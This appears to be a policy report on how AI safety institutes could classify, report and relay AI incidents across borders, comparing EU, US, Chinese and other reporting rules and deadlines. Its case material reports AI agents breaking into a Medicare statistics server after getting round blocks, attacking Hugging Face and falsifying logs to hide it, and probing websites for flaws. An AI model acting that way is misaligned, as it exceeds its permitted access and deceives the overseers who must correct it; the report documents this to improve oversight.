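Gomez and colleagues score Grok's images inconsistently. In their detailed results, the images reach only Level 3 even when added together, and the case escalates because regulators in 12 jurisdictions had opened investigations. Elsewhere in the same paper, the images add up to Level 4 or 5, and the case escalates on severity. Officials with a day or two to decide are unlikely to be more consistent than the framework's designers, who had more time. The scope criterion is also inconsistent. They say it excludes no field, yet the test discards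 the Gaza case because it is military, even though it has the highest estimated severity of the ten. They suggest referring such cases to another body.

The test is useful for finding faults like these, but it is weak evidence that the framework works. The team that ran it chose and scored the cases knowing how each had turned out. No second team scored the same cases independently, so nobody knows how often two institutes would agree. Two of the ten cases also overlap, because the planted disinformation is part of the Russian influence campaign.

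### How rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the AI Act and SB 53 and found three features that make rules miss incidents when developers must report them.

The theft of a model may never set off an alert that requires confirmed harm. A company may see that someone has stolen its model's weights, but it cannot see what the thief does with them in another country. Under SB 53, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the company may never learn of that harm.

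Alert thresholds can also miss harm by judging each incident by itself. SB 53's catastrophic threshold applies to "a single incident", so a thousand small harms with one cause are not counted together. DORA, the EU law on digital resilience in finance, addresses this by requiring firms to add together incidents with the same apparent cause over six months and report them as one major incident if the total is high enough.

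The last is relying on legal terms that nobody can test quickly. To decide whether an event breached EU obligations on fundamental rights, a company would have to identify all of those obligations and then work out what a breach of each would look like in its data. The paper recommends agreeing on measurable stand-ins for these terms before an incident happens.

Adding incidents together does not solve the problem of ongoing harms. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because people use ChatGPT all over the world, this harm would meet the cross-border criterion every day. Officials would soon ignore a daily alert, but if they accepted the harm as normal, they could miss it getting worse.

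Gomez and colleagues propose a remedy from banking, where some fraud is always going on. Bank regulators compare losses with a baseline and step in when losses rise beyond an agreed tolerance. For AI, an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm would set off the alert. Companies would first have to measure the same thing, which they don't do yet. Anthropic tracks "disempowerment", such as conversations that distort a user's view of reality, and finds severe potential for it in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Nobody can usefully compare that figure with OpenAI's. After agreeing on categories, companies would need to monitor them continuously before anyone could set tolerances.

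A trigger based on rates would have suited the Grok case. The account's image output rose about fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next, and an official could have acted on that jump without first judging how severe any single image was. The trigger would do much less about a harm whose rate was high from the start, because the baseline would make it look normal. Someone would still have to decide how much psychological harm is acceptable, and at present each company decides that for itself.

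### The Medicare breach, step by step

Gomez and colleagues published their paper two months before the Medicare breach, so the classification that follows is this report's own. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a briefing for the minister that repeated Services Australia's "low" rating and said the breach had no regulatory implications.

The incident clearly meets the first two criteria. OpenAI confirmed that its agent broke in, so we know an AI caused the incident, and none of the laws' exclusions applies to a civilian statistics portal.

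Of the immediate triggers, only loss of control could apply. In the stress test, an agent's attack on a software maintainer did not count as loss of control because the developer could still have intervened. By that standard, this breach doesn't count either, since nothing suggests that OpenAI couldn't have stopped its agent had it been watching. California's attorney general takes a broader view of what counts as losing control. The office sued OpenAI on November 16 and says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the claim. If failing to notice what an agent is doing counts as losing control, the breach escalates at this step regardless of the other criteria.

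The pattern criterion is met. According to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in the spring and attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests. The same behaviour in two developers' models points to a shared capability, which has a 90-day window. The Hugging Face attack came at most 27 days after the Medicare breach, but the paper does not specify whether the window is measured between incidents or back from the day of the assessment. Counting back from September 15, when Services Australia confirmed the weakness, gives at least 61 days, which only the 90-day window covers.

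Taken alone, the breach did little harm. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Prime Minister Albanese called the portal "non-sensitive". None of the ten harm categories covers a break-in itself. Privacy is the closest, but there is no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's personal data. Level 1 or 2 seems right, which is consistent with the agency's rating.

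The breach alone does not meet the cross-border criterion, because the harm was confined to Australia and was not spreading. Yet Australia clearly needed information from OpenAI's security team in San Francisco. Gomez and colleagues list an information gap as a reason for an "alert", and this step includes a question about whether the affected country can cope, but their written decision rule does not use the answer. The breach also does not meet the irreversibility criterion, because it left no permanent damage that would affect other countries.

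Whether the breach meets the remaining criterion, a near miss, is debatable. The portal was separate from the main Medicare systems, and Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise, so perhaps nothing worse was close to happening. But the agent had got round several blocks to run commands on a government health server, and the harm stayed small mainly because of what that server happened to hold. The same failure could clearly occur elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues admit they have not settled how to classify harm avoided by luck. The Medicare breach should end in "alert", as the Moltbook case did, because in both the failure was serious and the damage slight.

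The Australian incident gets a different result when officials assess it as part of the pattern. With incidents in Australia and Germany, the cluster has confirmed harm in two countries and goes to "escalate". The rules as written produce this result because officials who find a pattern must assess the incidents together. It is also the more sensible result, even with a minimum of Level 3, if the combined incidents reach that level. Other governments had little use for the details of one Australian statistics portal, but had good reason to want to know that agents from more than one company were breaking into outside systems. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that OpenAI's agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

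Australian officials could have seen at least part of this pattern in time. When a member of the minister's staff emailed on September 18 to ask about publicity, the email cited news reports of six other OpenAI incidents overseas. With a set of escalation criteria, officials could also have used the email to decide whether to raise an alert. The email would have made no difference under the existing laws. The breach killed or injured nobody, did far less than $1 billion in damage and involved no known deception of OpenAI, so it would not have been a critical safety incident in California, and it would be hard to call it a serious incident under the AI Act.

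### Too many alerts or too few

If the network sends too many alerts, its members will learn to ignore them. Some institutes are small, and each false alarm takes staff away from testing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, made a similar objection to a proposed US incident database. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he warned that overly sweeping requirements would burden companies and collect unnecessary information, and could "backfire".

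Missed alerts can do far more harm, particularly when the damage is permanent. Gomez and colleagues rely on an argument from environmental economics by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher: when an action might do irreversible damage and better information is on its way, keeping one's options open has value in itself. For incidents, this means starting from the worst plausible estimate of permanent harm and lowering it as facts come in. An official who starts with a low estimate may lose the chance to act. OpenAI takes a similar approach to public disclosure. In a framework published on September 16, it promises to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

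The argument is strong for stolen weights or a weapons plot, but if officials applied it to every complaint about a chatbot, they would have more worst cases than they could handle. Distinguishing "alert" from "escalate" could help avoid this. An unnecessary "alert" takes each recipient perhaps an hour to read. Even if all 80 of OpenAI's alleged incidents had reached the other institutes within a year, they would have received only about three every two weeks. An unnecessary "escalate" creates much more work, because it could oblige regulators in many countries to question a company and preserve evidence. It would therefore make sense to set a low bar for "alert" and a high one for "escalate", except for the short list of immediate triggers.

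Nobody can yet say where those thresholds should be. The ten cases in the stress test were all notable for some reason, so they can't be used to estimate how many ordinary incidents the framework would escalate by mistake. Several institutes could estimate this fairly easily by independently scoring the same random sample from the AI Incident Database, which has more than 1,300 numbered entries. The number of cases they escalated would give a first estimate of the workload, and the cases on which they disagreed would show which criteria needed rewriting before institutes had to apply them under a deadline.

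## How an institute would learn of an incident

An AI safety institute can discover some harms by testing a public product, as AI Forensics did with Grok. But when an agent misbehaves inside a company's own systems or on someone else's server, the institute usually depends on the company sending a developer report to some part of the government, and on that office telling the institute. In the Medicare case, Australia's institute heard about the breach 38 days after OpenAI recorded it internally.

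*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a shorter paper on the same ten test cases, describes an alert system as three layers. The bottom layer is data, meaning what can be detected and by whom. Definitions rest on the data, and triggers rest on the definitions. A trigger that needs data nobody holds will never work, however well it is drafted.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, sees the same problem in the planned US-China incident channel. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that require the major AI companies to report serious incidents.

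### Who must report, and by when

Few jurisdictions require incident reports about general-purpose AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted two as of July 2025, China and the European Union. California has since introduced a requirement, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027.

Under the EU rules, a market surveillance authority is a national regulator that polices products on the market. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

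| Rules | Who reports | To whom | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some providers | The provider or, where applicable, the user organisation becomes aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of EU law |
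| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Not specified | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice (2025 text) | Companies that signed it | AI Office | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
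| California's SB 53 (as signed in 2025) | Developers of the most powerful models | Office of Emergency Services | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large developers of such models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
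| China's cybersecurity incident measures (2025 text) | Network operators | Provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, its regulator and the police | The operator discovers a relatively serious incident | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (as first adopted) | Developers of the largest models | Ministry of Science and ICT | No clock for single incidents | None |
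| Japan's AI Promotion Act (2025 text) | Nobody | Nobody | No clock | None |

Most of these deadlines are much longer than the 48 hours Hodes allows for the next step, the exchange between states. Only the Chinese limits, California's 24-hour rule and Europe's two-day categories would get a report to any government that quickly. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* treats the Californian, New York and Chinese rules as signs of a shared principle that companies must not conceal serious safety problems. That seems right, but the rules apply to different events. The Chinese measures apply to cybersecurity incidents, so they would cover an agent that broke into a server but not a chatbot that harmed its users' mental health.

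South Korea and Japan both belong to the Network. South Korea's Act requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents and to send the ministry the results of their risk management, but it sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident. Japan's government can investigate AI harms and expects companies to cooperate, but companies have no duty to report harms without being asked.

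Every reporting deadline that does apply depends on what the company knows. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part in the Hugging Face breach and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company whose agents tamper with its evidence may discover an incident very late. A duty to monitor agents might therefore help more than a shorter deadline. In the Medicare breach, a shorter deadline could not have helped before OpenAI noticed the incident.

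### Europe's two duties

The AI Act contains two separate reporting duties, in Articles 55 and 73, which people often confuse. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a copy of its draft guidance, explains Article 73 and expressly excludes Article 55.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The article's limits in days are the longest the provider may wait. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission immediately whether or not it has acted.

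The duty to report under Article 73 probably binds almost nobody at present. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that Article 73 began to apply in August 2026, when the Act began to apply generally. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and until they apply it is hard to see which provider would have to report. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems already on the market on those dates will mostly stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly.

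The Omnibus also changed who will receive some of the reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as a move towards central enforcement by the AI Office. A company or group that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The same applies to high-risk systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Grok on X meets the other conditions in both cases, but an image generator is probably not a high-risk system.

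Article 55 matters more for an alert network. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Omnibus did not postpone the article. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

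The article does not define "undue delay", but the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines. Most leading developers signed the code in 2025, though Meta refused. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. Such a theft may not cause any of the four results in the Act's definition of a serious incident, so signatories appear to have promised to report some events before anyone has suffered harm.

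### What OpenAI reported to Brussels

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives some idea of how the European duty works in practice. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but did not report two other incidents.

One incident took place on DseWiki, a collaborative German website for developers. Between May 11 and July 2, OpenAI agents used the site to leave results and hints for later agents. According to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents and found that some agents had also tried to exploit the site's security flaws.

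The other concerned RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account.

Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki incident to the Commission. Commenting on the case on September 7, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) and EFE both linked that report to the German site. Regnier was probably referring to the report on Hugging Face, because Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the DseWiki case.

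Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to qualify. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that similar incidents in future may not be. If they are right, the AI Office cannot count on being told about such incidents.

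Outside researchers revealed both unreported cases. Institutes could themselves search the public traces that agents leave, without any new legal power. Such a search would not have found the Medicare breach, which left its traces on a government server.

The Hugging Face report also shows a route that Hodes does not discuss. OpenAI had no duty to tell the US government about the breach, but it did tell the EU. The AI Office represents the EU in the Network, so it could have sent the alert, and the American institute might then have learned from it what OpenAI's agents had done.

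### From the receiving office to the institute

In Europe, unusually, the office that receives the most important reports is also a member of the Network. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles earthquakes and wildfires, and New York's will go to a financial regulator. Neither agency is an AI safety institute or a member of the Network.

SB 53, as signed, allows California's emergency office to pass reports to the federal government but does not require it to, so the office could legally forward a report to CAISI the same day or not at all. If a developer used its full 15 days, the office forwarded the report at once, and CAISI took the full 48 hours to alert other countries, they would hear about the incident 17 days after the developer discovered it. Under New York's rule, the same chain would take five days if the state also forwarded the report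 at once.

China has the shortest reporting deadline in the table. However, Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an article for the opinion service Project Syndicate, that it has no specialised central body comparable to CAISSI. Several ministries and agencies share the oversight of AI companies. An alert could therefore reach the internet regulator within hours but have no obvious route to the people who could assess it technically.

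A workable domestic hand-over needs three things that most of these laws lack. The office that receives a report needs a duty to forward it, because permission alone leaves too much to individual officials. It also needs a deadline in hours and legal authority to share a company's confidential information with the institute, including information from reports that the office considers minor. Under a rule that covered only serious incidents, Australia's institute would have had to wait for news of the Medicare breach.

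Under the European Union's amended AI Act, the AI Office must "promptly transmit" the relevant information from a high-risk provider's report to the national authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. That may not be the country where the harm happened. If a company with its representative in Ireland harmed people in Italy, the AI Office would have to send the information to the Irish authority. Other EU rules on cooperation could fill the gap, but a network that copied this rule would risk alerting the wrong country first.

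The institute also needs people to read what arrives. Lee and Hedlin put CAISSI's budget at $15 million a year, while the Associated Press put it at $10 million. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a national hub for AI incident reports, probably run by NIST, and estimated that it would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Even the low estimate would take most or all of CAISSI's present budget.

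### The gap in American federal law

According to Lee and Hedlin, no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. This matters more than any gap in the state laws because most of the leading AI companies are American. Two bills on the subject, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress.

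The Trump administration has instead relied on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies commit to identifying and fixing safety problems. The accord does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no reporting deadlines. Lee and Hedlin add that it seems to leave most safety testing to the companies and that the government's role in checking the results is unclear.

The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a separate body, is developing ways for the government to receive reports of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents. Because it is not a regulator, another body would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules. In the version of their article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lee and Hedlin urge the White House either to publish its current framework for testing advanced models and make it binding, or to work with Congress on a law. They also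 want the Force to start building an effective way to respond to incidents.

The Force may still be useful to an alert network. A federal office that collected reports from companies and from the states would give other countries one place to call, even if companies reported voluntarily. But it could then promise to share only what companies chose to tell it, so an American 48-hour commitment would guarantee much less than one from a country that can compel reports.

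The state laws do not fill the gap. The Hugging Face hack fell below SB 53's threshold, so California had no right to a formal report about an American company's agents, although the EU received one.

### Voluntary routes

OpenAI has written rules for itself in a framework of September 16, which Euractiv describes as a way to speed up incident reporting. According to Infobae, the company wants standards for when and how to report misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and hopes that other developers will use them.

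A company can change its own framework at any time, and public disclosure cannot replace a confidential report. A government may need time to check its systems before attackers read about a weakness, as Australia did after the Medicare breach, but that does not justify delaying a report to its own institute or a trusted foreign one.

The other main route is information-sharing between companies. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models (such as ways to get round their safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the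 first year's exchanges led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, though it gives no examples.

This arrangement could carry warnings that no reporting law covers, including near misses, but for now they stay within the companies. The agreement lists nine permitted uses for shared information, and passing it to a government is not one of them. In slides for a workshop at NIST in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It is exploring "appropriate" sharing with governments, which would be the obvious place to connect the institutes. Even with that connection, the institutes might have learned nothing about Grok through the arrangement, because xAI is not on the list of members.

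Croxton and colleagues designed their hub to give companies a reason to report to the government voluntarily. A company could keep its identity secret from everyone except the hub's staff. A company that let other contributors see an anonymous, redacted version of its report would get earlier or fuller access to theirs. Employees who reported a danger would be protected from retaliation. The design follows American aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes directly to their regulator.

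NIST seemed a good host for similar reasons, because it sets standards and does not punish anyone. But a hub without enforcement powers would probably hear from careful companies and miss the ones with something to hide.

### Speed against accuracy

Companies reasonably object to very short deadlines. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if a company must find the root cause or measure the full impact before the deadline, it will either send an unreliable report or face an unrealistic burden. An institute that forwarded a mistaken report to nine other members could seriously harm a company and waste a lot of officials' time. OpenAI defended its delay in the Medicare case on similar grounds.

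Companies also fear legal exposure. A report may give prosecutors and private claimants their first evidence, and early guesses in it can later read as admissions. The Forum adds that companies will share less with each other if sharing could trigger a duty to report. Security is another worry, because a record of unfixed weaknesses in leading AI models would be a tempting target for spies.

The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in looser rules. But the Forum objects only to deadlines that leave no time for analysis, and a first report does not have to include analysis. Under Article 73, a provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate boxes for initial, follow-up and final reports. Under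 the code of practice, providers should send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

Staged reporting would have suited the Medicare breach. In August, OpenAI could have told Australia that one of its agents had run commands on the portal's server and that it did not yet know whether the agent had reached personal data. That would have been accurate and given Services Australia enough reason to investigate. The later finding that no patient records appeared to be involved could have followed in an update.

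Legal protection can answer part of the second objection. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing. California exempts reports under SB 53 from public-records requests. These rules do not give companies immunity, nor should they, since a company could then escape liability for serious harm by reporting it promptly. It would be enough to let courts and regulators use the underlying facts but bar them from treating an honest early estimate as an admission of wrongdoing. The security objection is harder to answer, and the best reply is to keep technical details out of the first report.

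Staged reports still leave companies some room to delay. The Commission's draft form asks for the date the company detected the incident and the date it became aware that the incident was reportable. Weeks can pass between the two dates while lawyers and engineers decide what has happened. If the reporting period starts only on the second date, a company that investigates slowly gets more time than one that investigates quickly. New York's rule is better on this point because its 72-hour period starts once the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred, even if it has not finished checking.

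## How a 24-to-48-hour deadline would run

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a state office. The 24 to 48 hours that Hodes proposes for the exchange between institutes would begin only after that report arrives, when most of the delay may already have happened.

### From the event to a foreign institute

An AI incident goes through four stages before a foreign institute learns of it. The first is detection, which lasts from the event until somebody, usually the developer, notices it. Next comes the developer report, which lasts from then until the company notifies a government office. Officials then carry out domestic validation, deciding whether the report is credible and meets the escalation criteria. Finally, in the relay, the domestic institute sends an incident alert to its counterparts abroad.

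Suppose an AI agent breaks into a foreign company's server on March 1. The developer notices ten days later and uses all of a 15-day reporting limit. Officials then take three days to check the report, and the institute takes its full 48 hours.

| Interval | Dates | Length | Rule that limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | March 1 to 11 | 10 days | None |
| Developer report | March 11 to 26 | 15 days | Domestic law |
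| Domestic validation | March 26 to 29 | 3 days | Usually none |
| Relay | March 29 to 31 | 2 days | The network's 48-hour limit |

The foreign institute hears about the break-in 30 days after it happens, and the network's rule covers only the last two of those days. Even if validation were instant, a 15-day reporting limit like California's would mean the institute heard 17 days after the developer became aware of the break-in. Cutting the developer's limit to 72 hours would save 12 days, compared with one day from halving the relay to 24 hours.

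Public health officials time outbreaks in a similar way. Their "7-1-7" target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible authorities and seven days to complete the first steps of a response. Since each interval has its own limit, officials can see which one ran over. In the March example, a network that timed only the relay could have recorded no delay.

### Clocks in other fields

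Governments already run several systems for urgent notices. The ones closest to the proposal differ a good deal in who must tell whom.

| System | Trigger | Clock | Contact point | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Event that may be an international public health emergency | 48 hours to assess an urgent report, then 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) | National focal point, reachable at all times | Binding on 196 countries |
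| Nuclear Early Notification Convention | Accident whose radiation could affect safety in another state | "Forthwith" | National contact, available continuously | Treaty with 136 parties |
| EU food alert system | Serious risk that may need rapid action in another member country | 48 hours to reach the European Commission, then 24 to reach other members | Duty officer, available at all hours | EU regulation |
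| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity) | Significant incident at a company in an important sector | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice; no hour limit between states | National response team or authority; one liaison office per state | EU directive, which states write into their own law |
| DORA (EU finance) | Major IT incident at a financial firm | 4 hours from classification, and 24 from awareness | The firm's supervisor | EU regulation |
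| Budapest Convention network | Request for help in a criminal investigation | No reporting clock | National contact, available at all hours | Treaty, for its parties only |

The food system comes closest to what Hodes wants. Under the European Union's 2019 rules for the Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF), a national contact point has 48 hours to alert the Commission after receiving a report of a serious risk. The Commission then has 24 hours to check the alert and send it to the other members. If everyone is on time, Denmark hears about a risk within three days of Spain's contact point learning of it. None of the other systems sets a limit in hours on the whole route from one national authority to another. But RASFF has an easier job than an AI network would, because its members share a body of food law and the Commission can take a state to court for ignoring that law.

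Under the international health rules, WHO may hear of an event 72 hours after the national authorities do, despite the best-known deadline of 24 hours. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2005) gives a state 24 hours to notify WHO, counted from the state's own assessment of the event. An annex to the Regulations requires states to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, as the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out.

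Other countries may wait longer. WHO must send them the information they need "as soon as possible" and in confidence. But unless the notifying state agrees, WHO cannot make the notice generally available to them until certain conditions are met, such as WHO declaring an emergency or confirming international spread. The current text, as amended in 2024, applies to 182 of the 196 countries, according to WHO's overview page *International Health Regulations*.

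The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) sets no deadline in hours. It obliges a state to notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, which must pass the notice on just as quickly. "Forthwith" is stricter than 48 hours, because a state that has the facts has no excuse to wait until the second day. It is also vaguer, because there is no particular hour at which a state is clearly late.

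Hodes's plan sets a deadline in hours for governments but not for companies, while NIS2 (European Union, 2022) does the opposite. Under NIS2, a company must warn its national authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and the warning must indicate whether the incident could have effects across borders. Those authorities then inform other affected member states "without undue delay".

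DORA has the shortest deadline. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), a financial firm must report within four hours of classifying an incident as major. This is feasible because the classification rests largely on numbers. The thresholds Gomez and colleagues list include 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and a financial impact above €100,000. An AI company that had to decide whether an incident infringed fundamental rights could not be as confident about when the four hours began.

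The Budapest network has a contact list but sets no deadline. An AI network could copy the list, but it would have to write its own alert rules.

### When the clock starts

"Within 24 to 48 hours" means 48 hours in practice, since a state that shares its data after 47 hours has kept its promise. Hodes does not make clear when the period starts. If it starts when a harm crosses a border, a state could miss the deadline weeks before anyone in its government heard of the incident.

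Starting the clock when officials confirm the incident would protect them from passing on false reports, but it would reward slow checking, as it does with companies. That loophole is hard to close. DORA requires a firm to report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. But a firm that takes more than 24 hours to classify the incident still gets four hours from the classification, so the 24-hour limit doesn't bind it. The health rules handle this better by limiting the time for the assessment itself.

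The relay's clock should probably start when a government office receives a developer report or another credible notice. The food system also starts its clock on receipt. Messages carry a time stamp, so the start time would be hard to dispute, and officials could not gain time by leaving an email unread. In the Medicare case, a 48-hour clock that started on receipt would have run out early on Saturday, September 12, while one that started when Services Australia confirmed the weakness would have run until the following Thursday.

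Governments could fairly object to this because they would be answerable for every office that might receive a report. The US federal government, for example, may not want to answer for an emergency agency in California. Each member could instead publish a list of the offices whose receipt of a report starts the clock. The list should include every office to which developers must report under its laws. Otherwise, a company could comply with the law without starting the clock.

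A small change to when a deadline starts can matter as much as a change to its length. After a consultation on the DORA limits, Europe's financial supervisors gave firms up to 24 more hours for the intermediate report and at least 72 more for the final one. They did this by counting each deadline from the previous report instead of from the incident's classification, according to the Council of the European Union.

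### Sending before the facts are in

Institutes could report in stages, as companies do under NIS2 and DORA. NIS2 requires a warning within 24 hours, a first assessment within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that. DORA follows a similar pattern and keeps the first notice short because the people writing it are also dealing with the incident.

Hodes's two deadlines could work the same way. Within 24 hours, an institute would report only that an incident had happened and which countries it might affect. Within 48 hours, it would send its first assessment, including what it still did not know. The nuclear convention calls only for data "as then available" and for further information at appropriate intervals. Under the food rules, missing information must not unduly delay an alert.

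Some warnings will rest on rumour. RASFF has a separate category for these, the "news notification", for risks that are reported by an informal source, based on unverified information or linked to a product not yet identified. Sending one is optional. The health rules go a little further, under which a state "should" keep WHO advised of an event even when it has too little information to complete the formal assessment. An AI network could use a similar label for a journalist's discovery or a researcher's online post. Recipients would know not to act against a company on that basis alone, but they could start checking their own systems.

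Domestic validation need not mean proving that a report is true. The European Commission checks food alerts without retesting the food. It checks that the notice is complete, legible, within the system's scope and written in language the other contact points will easily understand. It also looks for repeats of the same company, hazard or country of origin. If there is a risk, a mistake about the legal basis does not stop the alert. An AI institute could probably make equivalent checks in a few hours, and the search for repeats would help it apply the pattern criterion that Gomez and colleagues propose.

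The health rules also let WHO act when the country concerned has reported nothing. WHO may collect reports from other sources and ask the state to verify them. The state then has 24 hours to send a first reply and any public health information it has. States must also tell WHO, within 24 hours as far as practicable, about evidence of a risk outside their own territory, such as an infected traveller or contaminated goods.

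A duty to answer questions would suit AI well, perhaps better than the duty to notify. Under a 24-hour query rule, another institute could have asked CAISI on the day of Hugging Face's disclosure whether any American developer recognised the agents, instead of waiting five days for OpenAI to come forward. CAISI could not have forced OpenAI to answer, but the company would have found it awkward to ignore a direct question from its own government.

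### Nights, weekends and time zones

A limit in hours has to run through the weekend to be effective. DORA lets some firms wait until noon on the next working day when a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday. If a report is due at 1 am on Saturday, such a firm gains 59 hours, which is longer than Hodes's entire limit. Banks, trading venues and other important firms cannot delay their early reports this way.

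An AI network would need the strict version because its members' weekends start and end at different times. When it is 4 pm on a Friday in July in San Francisco, it is 9 am on Saturday in Canberra. A report that an American company files at the end of its working week would reach Australia when most offices are closed, and a reply sent from Canberra on Monday morning would arrive in California on Sunday.

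Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least five people, which is a lot for a small institute, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee covers about 40 of them. The food system requires only that each contact point have an on-duty officer whom others can reach in an emergency, presumably at home by phone. Outside the Commission's office hours, a contact point that sends an alert must also telephone the Commission, which then telephones the countries concerned. If the electronic system breaks down, contact points send alerts by email, and the same calls are required. An AI network should have a similar fallback, since an incident might involve the systems that its members use to communicate.

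### Corrections and missed deadlines

Fast alerts will sometimes be wrong. RASFF members must immediately send a follow-up when they have new information, and any contact point can ask for an alert to be withdrawn if its information appears unfounded, but the Commission needs the original sender's agreement to withdraw it. An AI network might not want to give the sender that veto, because a government that had wrongly accused a foreign company could be slow to admit it. A safer rule would let the sender withdraw an alert at any time and let other members attach an objection that every recipient sees. A member could also downgrade an incident from "escalate" to "alert" as facts came in, and the correction should go to everyone who received the original.

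DORA's rule for late reports is a sensible minimum. A firm that cannot meet a deadline must tell its supervisor before the deadline passes and explain why. The supervisor then at least knows that something has happened, which is the main purpose of an early warning.

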